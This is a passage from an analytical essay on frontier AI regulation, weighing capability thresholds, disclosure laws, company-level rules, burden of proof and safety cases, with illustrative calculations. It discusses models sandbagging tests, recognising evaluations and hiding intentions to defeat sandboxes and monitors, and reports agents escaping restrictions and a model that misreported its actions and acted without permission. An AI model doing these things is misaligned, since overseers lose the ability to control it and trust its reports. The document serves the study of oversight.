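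This is a large concession to people like Lofgren. A capability threshold that stops a developer from releasing a model is a substantive rule, so the weakness of its tests can be an argument against it. The two groups of academics also agreed more than their papers' titles suggest. Bommasani and colleagues wanted more transparency and thought a registry of capable models might help. The main difference is that they asked for further study of what developers should disclose, while Casper and colleagues wanted governments to require disclosure straight away.

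Casper and colleagues listed fifteen objectives for such rules. Twelve of them need no validated test of dangerous capabilities:

| Kind of rule | What it involves | Does it need a validated capability test? |
|---|---|---|
| Government institutes | Studying risks, evaluating systems and recommending good practice | No, and an institute could help to develop better tests |
| Registration and basic facts | Registering frontier models, and documenting their intended behaviour, computing resources, security and shutdown procedures | No |
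| Accountability | Making documents available, letting courts compare them, protecting whistleblowers and reporting incidents | No |
| Labels | Marking content as AI-generated | No |
| Monitoring after release | Reporting regularly on how people use a model and with what effects | No, but the developer needs some way to recognise misuse |
| Risk assessment | Internal assessments, independent assessments and plans to reduce the risks | A developer can start without one, but the conclusions depend on the quality of the tests |

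Published risk assessments can mislead people. *Bench-2-CoP* warned that a company could report many tests for bias and false statements while leaving whole categories of risk unexamined.

A related weakness of comparing developers in court is that it could lead them to think they are safe from blame as long as they do what everyone else does, though Casper and colleagues hoped it would make them compete to have the best safety practices. If every large developer used the same weak biology questions, a court would have no better practice to compare them with.

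Casper and colleagues also addressed the objection that the rules would be too burdensome. They replied that process rules generally cost less than substantive ones, and that the leading developers had already promised to do the most demanding things on the list. They also considered the fear some might have that these rules would lead to stricter ones, and answered that if this happened, it would be because the new information had persuaded policymakers. The reply on cost is convincing for registration, where the worst outcome is some unnecessary paperwork. An independent risk assessment can be much more expensive, so its value depends more on whether the assessor's tests can find anything.

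### Disclosure before thresholds

American states have mostly chosen disclosure. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that, after the veto of SB 1047, three state bills focused on transparency and moved away from some of the vetoed bill's most controversial provisions, such as developer liability. California then enacted SB 53, and New York and Illinois have passed laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) called mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praised SB 53 for giving the state the data it needs to deal with risks as they emerge. Both think tanks are usually sceptical of regulation, so their support suggests disclosure is politically easier than thresholds.

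Anthropic proposed a version of this in July 2025. The largest developers would publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a summary of their tests for each model, and the law would forbid them to lie about whether they were following the framework. This information would help policymakers decide whether to add rules. Anthropic already did most of this voluntarily, so it would have had to change little. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* likewise notes that much of SB 53 codifies what major companies already claim to do. Even so, a legal duty prevents a company from quietly ending its disclosures when they become embarrassing.

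Deciding on thresholds later is a problem because nobody has to say when. A disclosure law can produce years of reports without committing a legislature to act on any of them. The blueprint would help by identifying in advance which findings should lead to which rules.

Officials may also act before there is an agreed standard. In August 2026 the advocacy group ARI (2026) wrote that the Trump administration was regularly preventing the release of frontier models "based on unspecified criteria". If that is accurate, the government is already judging which models are too dangerous without a statutory test, and the lack of one makes its judgements harder for anyone else to examine.

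### Regulating the company

A bad test can also do damage when a law uses it to decide whom to cover. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, proposed regulating the companies that build the most advanced systems and identifying them by features of the company. They suggested, as an illustration, covering any developer that had spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or planned to in the current one.

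SB 1047 set its threshold by the computing power used to train a model, at 10^26 operations. This made sense while progress came mainly from larger training runs. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that regulators could then roughly predict a model's capabilities from the resources that went into it. But in September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which did better by spending more time reasoning before it answered. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at coding and mathematics, although it would almost certainly have fallen outside SB 1047. Counting the operations is also difficult, because a regulator would have to decide whether to include the computing power used to generate artificial training data, or used in a training run that failed and had to start again.

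The alternative to a spending rule is to apply the law to models with dangerous capabilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan objected that experts still disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them. These properties may also emerge during training, when they are hardest to assess. And if finding a dangerous property brings a developer under the law, the developer has a reason not to look for it. Under a spending rule, a developer cannot escape regulation by testing less, and regulators can check its accounts more easily than its biology test results.

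Regulating a company also covers dangers that testing a single model would miss. A foreign government might steal an important training method, or an employee might sabotage the systems that keep a model under control. Somebody could also combine two of a developer's models, a capable one with no knowledge of dangerous biology and a weaker one with that knowledge.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also argued against regulating mainly the uses of AI, partly because users can't detect or correct many of the dangers that training introduces. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) offers some theoretical support. In its mathematical model, weak rules only for the businesses adapting an AI system can make the system less safe overall, while suitable standards for both those businesses and the original developer can make it safer.

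Companies might try to avoid a spending threshold by dividing their budgets among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan thought courts could handle this, as they do in banking and labour law, especially with so few companies to watch. A harder problem is that dangerous capabilities may spread to cheaper models, so that a small developer could spend far less than $1 billion and still build a model that helps people make biological weapons. Ball and Ramakrishnan admitted that they had no very good answer to this. A capability threshold would cover the small developer if the test worked.

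### What company-level rules still need from tests

A spending threshold determines which companies the law covers, but not what they must do. Ball and Ramakrishnan left the requirements open and described possibilities ranging from simple disclosure to the constant inspections that nuclear plants face.

Some of these duties need no capability test. An inspector can check whether a developer vets its staff, protects its training methods and has a chief risk officer who reports to the board. People in other industries have experience answering such questions about a company.

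Other duties would still depend on the tests. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggested that developers might have to disclose periodically whether they had discovered major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in their models. A company that hasn't looked has nothing to disclose, so this duty would bring back part of the incentive not to look. Their proposal reduces that incentive by also requiring developers to describe their tests, which would expose a company that had barely tried. But a regulator would still need to know whether a serious effort could have found the danger.

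The same is true when the law requires a developer to manage its risks. The framework that Anthropic published under SB 53 describes how the company assesses and mitigates threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. To manage these risks, the company has to find out what its models can do, and a regulator checking how well it manages them has to judge those findings. Ball and Ramakrishnan conceded that their approach does not remove the difficulty of detecting new capabilities or measuring the risks.

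Company-level regulation makes some mistakes less harmful. A developer whose tests missed a danger would still have to protect its models, report incidents and accept audits. A dangerous model might still reach the public, but more people could notice and respond.

A government could reduce its dependence on tests further by requiring the same strong safeguards from every large developer. Developers of harmless models would then have to apply safeguards those models didn't need, and regulators would have to decide how strong the safeguards should be without knowing how dangerous the models were. If a model might be too dangerous for any available safeguard, regulators without a valid test could rely on their own judgement or refuse permission until the developer proved that the model was safe.

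## The case for making developers prove safety instead

If a regulator can refuse permission until a developer proves that its model is safe, a test that finds nothing wrong is no longer enough. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) works out what such a rule would require. Barnett and Thiergart, who were both at MIRI, wanted developers to keep testing their models, but they objected to the usual inference from "our tests found no danger" to "the model is not dangerous".

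### What a clean result takes for granted

Before releasing a model, a developer lists the ways it could cause serious harm, designs tasks to serve as proxies for those harms, and tries to get the model to complete the tasks. If the model can't, the developer treats it as safe to release. Barnett and Thiergart found three assumptions in this reasoning.

The developer assumes its list of threats is complete. A team that tests whether a model can help make known viruses won't learn whether it can help attack a water supply if nobody on the team thought of that threat. To test for misuse, the team has to anticipate everything malicious people might think of, which is difficult if those people work for a government. The list may never be complete for a model acting on its own, because the model might find a way to cause harm that no human has considered.

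The developer also assumes that its proxy tests are valid. Failing a proxy test is evidence that a model is safe only if a model must be able to pass the test to succeed at the dangerous task. For example, a model could fail a test of recalling laboratory procedures from memory and still be a good adviser to someone who gives it the textbook.

Finally, the developer assumes that its elicitation was adequate. For misuse, testers only need to get as much out of the model as an attacker could, and the developer can give them an advantage by letting them further train a version without safety training, while the public gets only a monitored service. For a model acting on its own, testers would have to get close to the limit of what it can do. Barnett and Thiergart saw no way to show that testers had done this, particularly if a model might underperform on purpose.

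Developers also use tests to decide whether to keep training, since some models might be dangerous even before release. A thief could steal the weights, or the model could break out of the developer's systems. Testers therefore look for precursor capabilities, which are milder abilities that they expect to see before the dangerous ones. All three assumptions still apply, and they are harder to defend for a model that doesn't exist yet. Forecasting adds four more:

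- The precursor has to be necessary. A model will probably learn basic programming before it can write a well-hidden back door, but researchers have no rigorous way to establish such an order in general.
- The gap between the precursor and the danger has to be wide enough, and the tests frequent enough, for testers to notice in time. If one underlying improvement produces both abilities, there may be no gap.
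- Testers have to track everything that makes models better, including data, design and training methods as well as computing power. Barnett and Thiergart thought this might be feasible if developers reported honestly.
- The forecasts have to be accurate. Forecasters could earn trust with a good record, but they don't have one, and there may not be many generations of models left in which to build it.

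Barnett and Thiergart wanted regulators to make each developer publish and justify its assumptions, and outside experts to review the justifications. Development would stop if the tests revealed an unacceptable danger or if the justifications were missing or inadequate. For high-risk systems, they thought the assumptions should hold "with very high probability".

If a regulator strictly applied a rule requiring developers to prove safety, it would stop the most advanced projects whatever the tests found, because the rule's own proponents say nobody can currently justify several of the assumptions such a proof would need. The regulator would also need a way to decide which systems are high-risk. If the regulator used a capability test for this, a weak test could let a dangerous system escape the rule. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending threshold would avoid this problem.

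### Why a test sets only a lower bound

Barnett and Thiergart's companion paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, explains why a clean result is such weak evidence. A model that breaks into a test server can do at least that much. If it fails, either it lacks the ability or the testers have not found the right prompt, tool or training to bring the ability out. Tests therefore give a lower bound on what the model can do, and there is no accepted method for finding the upper bound.

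The two bounds can be far apart. GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 per cent of one class of software flaws in an early benchmark, but with better supporting tools it exploited 71 per cent at the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. Models can also learn during a task, so one that narrowly fails at every component of an attack might acquire the missing skill from an attacker's instructions.

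More thorough testing could help with misuse, because testers would only have to outperform the attackers. Testers would lose their advantage if the weights leaked, since attackers could then also train the model further. More thorough testing helps less with a model that deliberately hides its abilities. Developers can try to bring out a hidden skill by training the model on examples of success, but nobody can supply examples of an attack that no human has invented.

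Barnett and Thiergart concluded that a dangerous test result is a good reason to act, but a clean result is not, by itself, a reason to continue. A dangerous result can also show the latest point at which action is necessary.

Taken literally, this objection goes too far, because it would apply even to a model that can't write a coherent paragraph. Evaluators don't need a complete theory of elicitation to conclude that such a model can't give useful advice on weapons. The objection is much stronger for a model that already does parts of a dangerous task well, which is the kind of model capability thresholds are meant to catch. Barnett and Thiergart also acknowledged that future models might depend less on special tools, which would make their abilities easier to bring out.

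### Who has to prove what

The evidence about a model may show that it is dangerous, show that it is safe, or show neither. The burden of proof matters only in the third case. If tests can't establish an upper bound on what a model can do, almost every advanced model not already shown to be dangerous will fall into that case, and what happens to it will depend on whether its developer must prove it safe or others must prove it dangerous.

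Gabriel Alfour, an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI, argued in a 2026 essay, *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad*, that outside evaluators have helped to put the burden of proof on the wrong people. Torchbearer Community, a group Alfour co-founded, sums up one of his main points in *evaluating ai capabilities*, which says that even a trustworthy warning matters only if someone is required to act on it, and that no meaningful regulation yet stops a model because of an evaluation.

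Leading AI scientists have warned that the technology could cause human extinction, though they disagree about how likely this is, when it might happen and how to prevent it. Alfour argued from these warnings that companies should not be free to pursue such research until they can show that it won't kill everyone. Evaluators work under the opposite rule, which lets a company proceed unless a charity or government agency demonstrates that a particular model is dangerous. He cited the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models for the British government and states that it does not aim to designate any system as "safe".

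He also claimed that evaluations draw money and attention away from the campaign for binding rules, and urged funders to reconsider. He recommended ControlAI as one of the alternatives, so he had an interest in the conclusion. He gave no figures for how much effort evaluators had diverted, or for what their funders would otherwise have supported.

Readers made several good replies in the comments:

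- Some of the regulation that Alfour said was missing already exists. Commenters listed the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and one thought that evaluators had often been instrumental in getting such laws passed. But most of these laws require developers to test and disclose, and don't stop a model because of its results.
- Legislators find it hard to pass a rule that nobody knows how to carry out. If competent evaluators already exist, a law only has to make their work compulsory.
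- The public already has to persuade legislators before any new rule can pass. This is true, but it concerns the burden of getting a law through. Once legislators are persuaded, they can still write a law that makes the developer prove safety.

Another reader thought the essay overstated its case but offered an argument in Alfour's favor. Telling non-experts that a model can't yet cause a catastrophe may make them complacent about the next one, so the reader saw some merit in selectively sharing information that leads people to act. Reassuring results do carry this risk, but selective reporting is a poor remedy, because an evaluator who published only alarming results would soon lose the credibility that makes a warning useful.

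The choice is also less stark than Alfour suggested. Anthropic accepted part of the burden of proof with Claude Opus 4, which it released under stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out the danger. Barnett and Thiergart wanted to go further and halt development if developers failed to justify the assumptions.

### Evaluators who need the company's permission

Alfour doubted that outside evaluators are independent enough to make the usual arrangement work. Companies decide whether and when an evaluator gets access to a model, and under what confidentiality terms. He quoted METR's chief executive, who had declined to describe its early work as meaningful oversight, partly because METR had no formal authority to alert anyone if it found something worrying. Insiders, whom he did not name, had also told him that they would lose their access if they publicly criticized a company.

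He also pointed out that many evaluators had worked at AI companies or knew their leaders socially. One commenter compared this to financial regulation, where expertise is scarce and people often move between banks and regulators, and wanted critics to look at what evaluators do. Another answered that people from the same social circle are likely to share blind spots. Access is a more serious problem, because even an evaluator with no ties to the industry can't examine a model without it.

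Other research supports the complaint about access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time, which can make their work less rigorous. SecureBio, for example, had four days with Astra. The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access but does not define the term.

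Outsiders also run less than half of the testing that companies cite. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations from 75 reports that developers published with new models, and found that 68 per cent were internal. Some outside evaluators received funding from developers whose models they helped to assess. The industry association, the Frontier Model Forum, gives internal teams the main role in its *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) and describes outside assessments as a complement "where appropriate".

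Evaluators can negotiate better terms. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes METR's Frontier Risk Report, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided non-public information and let METR publish without their approval. The published version still left out some supporting context without marking each omission. The paper also warns about exit clauses, which let a developer block publication of unwelcome findings. The public then learns only that a review took place.

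*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes a design that would reduce the company's control over what happens to the findings. An oversight body would receive the evaluator's full report, including confidential material, and the public would get a statement of what the evaluation covered, its overall result and its limitations.

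Putting the burden of proof on developers would strengthen the evaluators' position. At present, a company that refuses to give evaluators access to its model loses little, because it can usually release the model anyway. If it needed a convincing outside review before release, refusing access would delay its product. But the company might then look for the most lenient reviewer, so someone else would have to choose the reviewer.

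### Whether an evaluation has ever held a model back

Alfour wrote that, as far as he knew, no external evaluation had ever forced a company to do anything. He also believed that none had led to a model being blocked, postponed or constrained before release. The best check on these claims is the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Stephen Casper and three colleagues published in November 2026. They collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. From 1,120 findings, they picked out 211 that described a possible safety hazard in an identifiable model or developer.

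The researchers judged that 179 of these findings involved a significant risk, and looked for a specific and proportionate response from the company to each, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A response counted only if the company documented it publicly and attributed it to the finding. The researchers found no such response to 154 of the 179, or 86 per cent. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 hazards in some documented way, but only one case involved binding action.

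Alfour was therefore nearly right about compulsion. His claim that evaluations had never constrained a model is less clearly right, because companies responded publicly to the other 25 significant findings, though some of those responses may have come after release. The study may also undercount responses, because it would miss fixes that a company made quietly or without crediting the evaluator. Secret fixes can still protect people, but they don't help outsiders judge whether evaluations work.

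Government decisions don't settle the question either. If ARI is right that the Trump administration has been preventing releases, outsiders can't tell whether an evaluation was the reason.

Internal tests have had more visible effects. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited two signs of growing risk: early evidence that Astra might have reached the "Critical" threshold, and a July incident in which the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results.

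A month later, OpenAI shelved the release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model had done worse than its predecessor in internal tests of alignment, meaning how well a model does what people want (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*). It was not always honest about which actions it had taken, and it sometimes pushed ahead without permission or used outside tools when this might be unsafe.

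Tests clearly stopped a release in this case, but they were not dangerous-capability evaluations and no outside evaluator ran them. OpenAI also had ordinary business reasons to hold back a model that misled its users. Sam Altman, its chief executive, presented this as a normal decision about a product that would not have been good for users. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, so the company still had a new model to sell. The episode shows that a developer will sometimes act on its own bad results, but it doesn't show what a developer would do if its best product were safe for customers but dangerous to everyone else.

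### Safety cases

Many people who want developers to carry the burden of proof favour the safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and note that safety-critical industries have used them. The developer starts with a main claim, for instance that a training run will not let a model cause serious harm outside the laboratory, then divides it into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. The assumptions that Barnett and Thiergart listed would become claims that need support, and a reviewer could reject the whole case if one of them failed.

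In September 2026, on the day the news about GPT-6.1 Astra broke, OpenAI endorsed a version of this approach. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documentation would amount to a full safety case, but it may fall well short of proof. OpenAI called a full safety case an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged how hard it would be to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power when each new level of capability brings new complexity.

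The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines under which developers would remove training tasks that reward cheating and keep tamper-proof records of the model's actions. They would also attack their own sandboxes, the closed computer environments that hold a model during training, to find ways out. A live monitor would alert a staff member and pause the run if the model misbehaved. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal use or public release.

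By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model moved from research to employee use, and another before public release. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of its foundation's board oversees them. The company must therefore argue that a model is safe, but its own people still decide whether to accept that argument. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a joint safety standards body, which thezvi welcomed, but a body founded by the companies would not by itself provide an independent judge.

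### The tests inside the argument

A developer can argue for safety in several ways, and it needs tests for all of them:

| Claim in the safety case | Likely evidence | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The model is too weak to cause serious harm | Capability tests find no dangerous skill | Better prompts, tools or training might reveal one |
| The model can't get out of its sandbox | Red teams try to escape and fail | A more capable model might find a way they missed |
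| Monitors would catch dangerous behaviour | The monitors detect known examples | The model might do something unlike the examples, or hide its reasoning |
| The model reliably follows human intentions | It behaves well in alignment tests | It might behave differently when it recognises a test |

Like a failed attempt to draw out a skill, a failed attempt to escape from a sandbox shows only that these attackers did not succeed this time. OpenAI met this problem in September, when an agent in training got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The guidelines also recommend tracking how often models recognise that they are being tested, with a threshold that blocks further progress, but applying that threshold requires yet another measurement.

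A safety case still uses unproven tests as evidence, but it can make the developer less dependent on any one of them. Some of the evidence is also much easier to check than a capability score. For example, an engineer can check whether a training cluster is connected to the internet without knowing how capable the model is.

The benefit of using several safeguards depends on whether they fail independently. Suppose a developer's sandbox, monitor and alignment training each have a one-in-ten chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is one in a thousand. But a model that could recognise tests and hide its intentions might defeat all three for the same reason, and the chance could then be close to one in ten. In that case, a developer that multiplied the failure rates from its tests would badly underestimate the risk.

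Making developers prove safety also gives them a reason to pay for better tests. Under a capability threshold, a developer can profit from a weak test, because missing a danger lets it release the model sooner. If the developer has to convince a sceptical reviewer, a weak test delays the release. The reviewer can also object to a poor method before anyone gets hurt. This partly answers the problem with Karnofsky's plan, that nobody complains when a test misses a danger. But it works only if reviewers have the expertise and authority to say no, and a developer may find it cheaper to write a more persuasive document than to run a better trial.

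Developers and regulators would also have to decide when a safety case is necessary. OpenAI's November proposal would require one when a model crosses capability thresholds based partly on perplexity. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which draws on reporting by TechCrunch, OpenAI's chief scientist accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published figures with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. If a figure is wrong, a developer might never have to make a safety case for its model. Requiring a safety case for every large training run, as the September guidelines do for reinforcement learning, avoids this problem.

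The most serious practical objection is the potential delay. If mature risk management takes decades, as Karnofsky thought it could, a strict reviewer might have to reject every advanced model for that long. Barnett and Thiergart would accept a halt on those terms, but most companies and governments would probably press for a more lenient standard. Under that standard, the reviewer would have to decide how far to trust unvalidated tests, as regulators already do with capability thresholds.

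## What the three positions disagree about

Much of the dispute is about a few quantities, such as how often a test detects a dangerous capability when a model has one, and how many years will pass before a good test exists. The detection rate largely determines how much a reviewer should trust a test that finds nothing. Two calculations with invented numbers can show which quantities matter most, though they do not estimate the value of any real test or law.

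### When a pass is informative

Suppose evaluators test 1,000 models, of which 50 have a dangerous capability. The test detects 70 per cent of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the harmless ones, so 15 dangerous models and 855 harmless ones pass. A model that passes therefore has a 1.7 per cent chance (15 in 870) of being dangerous, compared with 5 per cent for a model picked at random before the test.

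If the test detects only 20 per cent of the dangerous models, it misses 40 of them. 895 models pass, and the chance that any one of them is dangerous is 4.5 per cent, barely below the original 5 per cent. The developer has learned almost nothing from the pass, but its report would look the same as one based on the better test.

If the detection rate were 10 per cent, the same as the false alarm rate, a pass would be no evidence of safety. If the detection rate were even lower, a pass would be slight evidence of danger. This could happen if dangerous models recognised the test and deliberately underperformed while harmless models did their best.

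A pass also becomes less reassuring as dangerous models become more common, even if the test stays just as accurate. If 500 of the 1,000 models had the capability, the test that detects 70 per cent would miss 150 of them, and a model that passed would have a 25 per cent chance of being dangerous.

In practice, nobody knows the detection rate, because evaluators have no set of AI models already known to have the capability. In *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024), Bova, Di Stefano and Han built a mathematical model of this kind of testing and considered how to apply it to published evaluations by METR and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. They concluded that detection rates are hard to infer from real evaluations.

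In their model, though, repeated testing can partly make up for weak tests. AI systems move up a scale of danger from 0 to 10, with a threshold at 5. When fairly weak tests covered the whole scale evenly, the chance of never noticing that a system had crossed the threshold was just under 10 per cent, because each further increase in danger was another opportunity to detect it. When there was little testing above level 6, the chance rose to 40 per cent. These numbers are also illustrative, and repetition helps only if the tests fail for different reasons. If an AI system hides its abilities from every test, more tests of the same kind won't help much.

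### Adopting now or waiting

A weak test might be worth using if its use leads to a better one. Imagine a legislature that can adopt a testing regime now, meaning a set of rules under which developers must test their models and act on the results, or wait until a good test exists. Its choice depends on five quantities:

- *b* is the yearly benefit of a regime that uses the weak test, compared with having no regime.
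- *B* is the yearly benefit of a regime that uses a good test.
- *w* is the number of years until a good test exists if the legislature does not adopt the rule.
- *s* is the number of years by which the rule brings the good test forward.
- *d* is the number of years that the weak rule survives after the good test exists.

Both benefits are what remains after subtracting costs, such as delayed products and unnecessary safeguards.

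If the legislature waits, it gets nothing for *w* years and then *B* every year. If it adopts the rule now, it gets *b* every year for *w* − *s* + *d* years and then *B* every year, because the good test arrives after *w* − *s* years but the weak rule stays in force for another *d* years.

Over a long period, both choices end with the good regime, so the difference comes from the early years. Adopting now adds *w* − *s* + *d* years of the weak regime. It also changes when the good regime begins, which happens *s* years earlier because the rule speeds up research and *d* years later because the weak rule lingers. Relative to waiting, adopting now therefore gains:

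*b*(*w* − *s* + *d*) + *B*(*s* − *d*)

Suppose a good test is five years away, and adopting a weak rule now would bring it forward by one year, but the weak rule would stay in force for three years after the test arrived. The legislature would get seven years of the weak regime but lose two years of the good one. Adoption is better than waiting if 7*b* is greater than 2*B*, so a year of the weak regime has to be worth more than about 29 per cent of a year of the good one.

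If *s* is at least as large as *d*, the good regime starts no later than it would have otherwise, so any positive *b* is enough. Only the difference between *s* and *d* affects the result, so replacing an outdated test a year sooner helps as much as inventing the better test a year sooner. A legislature that can't do much to speed up research could still shorten *d*, for example by making the rule expire unless legislators vote to renew it.

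People who expect a good test soon should demand more from a weak one. If the other numbers stay the same, the weak regime has to be worth half as much as the good one when a good test is two years away, but only 9 per cent as much when it is 20 years away.

The benefit *b* can also be negative, because a test can give false reassurance. Suppose developers would put moderate safeguards on all 1,000 models in the first calculation if there were no test. With the test, they put strict safeguards on the models it flags and remove the safeguards from those that pass. If the test detects 20 per cent of the dangerous models, 10 get better protection and 40 lose what they had. The public could easily be worse off, and adopting the rule would then make sense only if it brought the good regime forward by enough to outweigh the harm.

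### How each position sets the quantities

Few people in this dispute give figures, but their arguments imply rough values:

| Quantity | Adopt early and revise | Keep unproven tests out of binding rules | Make developers prove safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit of the weak regime (*b*) | Positive, because the likely alternative is almost no risk management | Small or negative for a capability threshold, positive for disclosure | Negative if a pass lets a dangerous model go ahead |
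| Wait for a good test (*w*) | Possibly decades | Short enough to make waiting worthwhile, for those who would wait | Possibly forever, for some dangers |
| Time the rule saves (*s*) | Large, because people learn by using the tests | Small, or negative if developers avoid looking for dangers | Larger if developers have to convince a sceptical reviewer |
| Time the weak rule lingers (*d*) | Short for company policies, long for laws | Long | Short if reviewers can reject a poor method |

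Researchers can gather evidence on most of these disagreements. They can hide skills in models and count how many a test finds, check whether better tests appeared because of a rule, and measure how long outdated tests stayed in use. How long a good test will take to develop is harder to study because it is a forecast.

Karnofsky's forecast of decades implies a large *w*, and his hope that companies would learn by using rough tests implies a large *s*. Both favour acting early. But he thought laws were much harder to revise than company policies, so his argument supports early company commitments more strongly than early laws.

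Ball and Ramakrishnan worried that a capability threshold would discourage developers from looking for dangers. Less searching could delay a good test, so *s* could be negative. If the rule delayed the test by a year instead of bringing it forward by a year, the weak regime in the original example would have to be worth 44 per cent as much as the good one, up from 29 per cent. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expected lawmakers to update a spending threshold less often than a threshold based on models, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models do.

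Economists have had a similar disagreement about adopting AI itself. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, modelled a society that learns about a technology's risks over time, and found that it should adopt the technology gradually. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, replied that the answer depends on how people learn. Delay can be useful if they learn as time passes, which he called "lab learning", but faster adoption can be better if harms come to light only when people use the technology. Even a regulator who expects the technology to do more harm than good might allow some use of it to find out, especially if the regulator can withdraw it afterwards.

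The same question largely determines *s*. If laboratories would produce better tests whatever the law required, a rule saves little time. If researchers mainly learn by applying rough tests to real decisions, a rule might save years. But in Gans's basic model, full adoption is certain to reveal any harm, whereas a testing rule can be in force for years without anyone noticing that the test misses dangerous models.

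Learning also has to affect later decisions. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models how businesses adopt AI, and treats a limited trial as worth paying for only because it can improve the later decision. Similarly, a testing rule could teach researchers a great deal but bring little benefit if legislators never revised it.

Barnett and Thiergart would halt development if a developer could not justify its assumptions, so the alternative to the weak regime in the years before a good test would be a halt rather than no rule. Let *H* be the yearly benefit of that halt, minus what people lose by not having better AI. If the halt does not affect how long it takes to develop the good test, having the halt as the alternative lowers the gain from adopting the weak regime by *H* for each of the *w* years.

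In the five-year example, if the halt is half as good as the good regime, the weak regime has to be worth 64 per cent as much as the good one. If the halt is as good as the good regime, the weak regime has to be as well. But if the halt does more harm than good, *H* is negative and the weak regime becomes easier to justify. Two people could therefore agree completely about the tests and still disagree about the policy, because one thinks a halt would be much more harmful.

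### If a good test never arrives

The formula assumes that someone will eventually develop a good test. If nobody does, neither choice leads to the good regime, so *B*, *s* and *d* no longer matter. The legislature is then choosing between *b* every year and nothing, so only the sign of *b* matters. A weak test is worth using indefinitely if it does even slightly more good than harm, and otherwise not worth using.

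In their companion paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart give reasons to take this case seriously, at least for models acting on their own, for which they find no reliable approach even in theory. They are more hopeful about misuse. A good test of whether a model can help with biological weapons might therefore be five years away, while one for loss of control might never arrive, so a legislature should do the calculation separately for each danger.

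A good test would not have to be perfect. Karnofsky acknowledged in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) that it will probably never be possible to fully rule out a dangerous capability. But if the test in the first calculation detected 95 per cent of dangerous models, a model that passed would have only a 0.3 per cent chance of being dangerous. Whether that is low enough depends on how much harm the model could do.

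If the sign of *b* is in doubt, a legislature can make the rule one-sided. A flagged model would need stricter safeguards, but a pass would not remove any safeguards the developer would otherwise have used. On paper, dangerous models that the test missed would keep the same safeguards, and the main drawback would be false alarms. People might still relax after a pass, so the rule would reduce the risk of false reassurance without removing it.

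A halt until a good test exists would become permanent in this case. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) examines a related problem with proposals that limit the monthly risk of catastrophe and also promise to end any delay by a certain date. A regulator can guarantee both only by assuming some minimum rate of progress in safety research. If progress might be slower than that, the regulator has to be prepared to extend the delay or accept more risk.

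### What the calculation leaves out

The formula weights every year equally, but the benefits of both regimes will probably change over time. A weak test is most useful while models are clearly incapable, so *b* may fall. Suppose the weak regime provides 40 per cent of the good regime's benefit for two years and nothing after that. In the five-year example, adopting the weak regime would be worthwhile if its benefit lasted all seven years, but not if it lasted only two.

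Bova and colleagues ran a simulation in which competition led developers to spend less on new tests. The existing tests worked well for a while, but then AI systems outgrew them and the estimates of danger quickly became much too low. A regime that relied on such tests could have a good early record just before it failed.

The choice also depends on when the danger is greatest. In the five-year example, waiting leaves the public without a regime for the first five years, while adopting now leaves it with a weak test in years six and seven, when it could have had a good one. Danger that peaks early therefore favours adoption, and danger that peaks in those last two years favours waiting. Climate economists face a similar choice between cutting emissions now and waiting to learn how strongly the climate responds. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance*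 (2026) explains that waiting can be best when people learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, while slow learning and fast-approaching tipping points favour early action.

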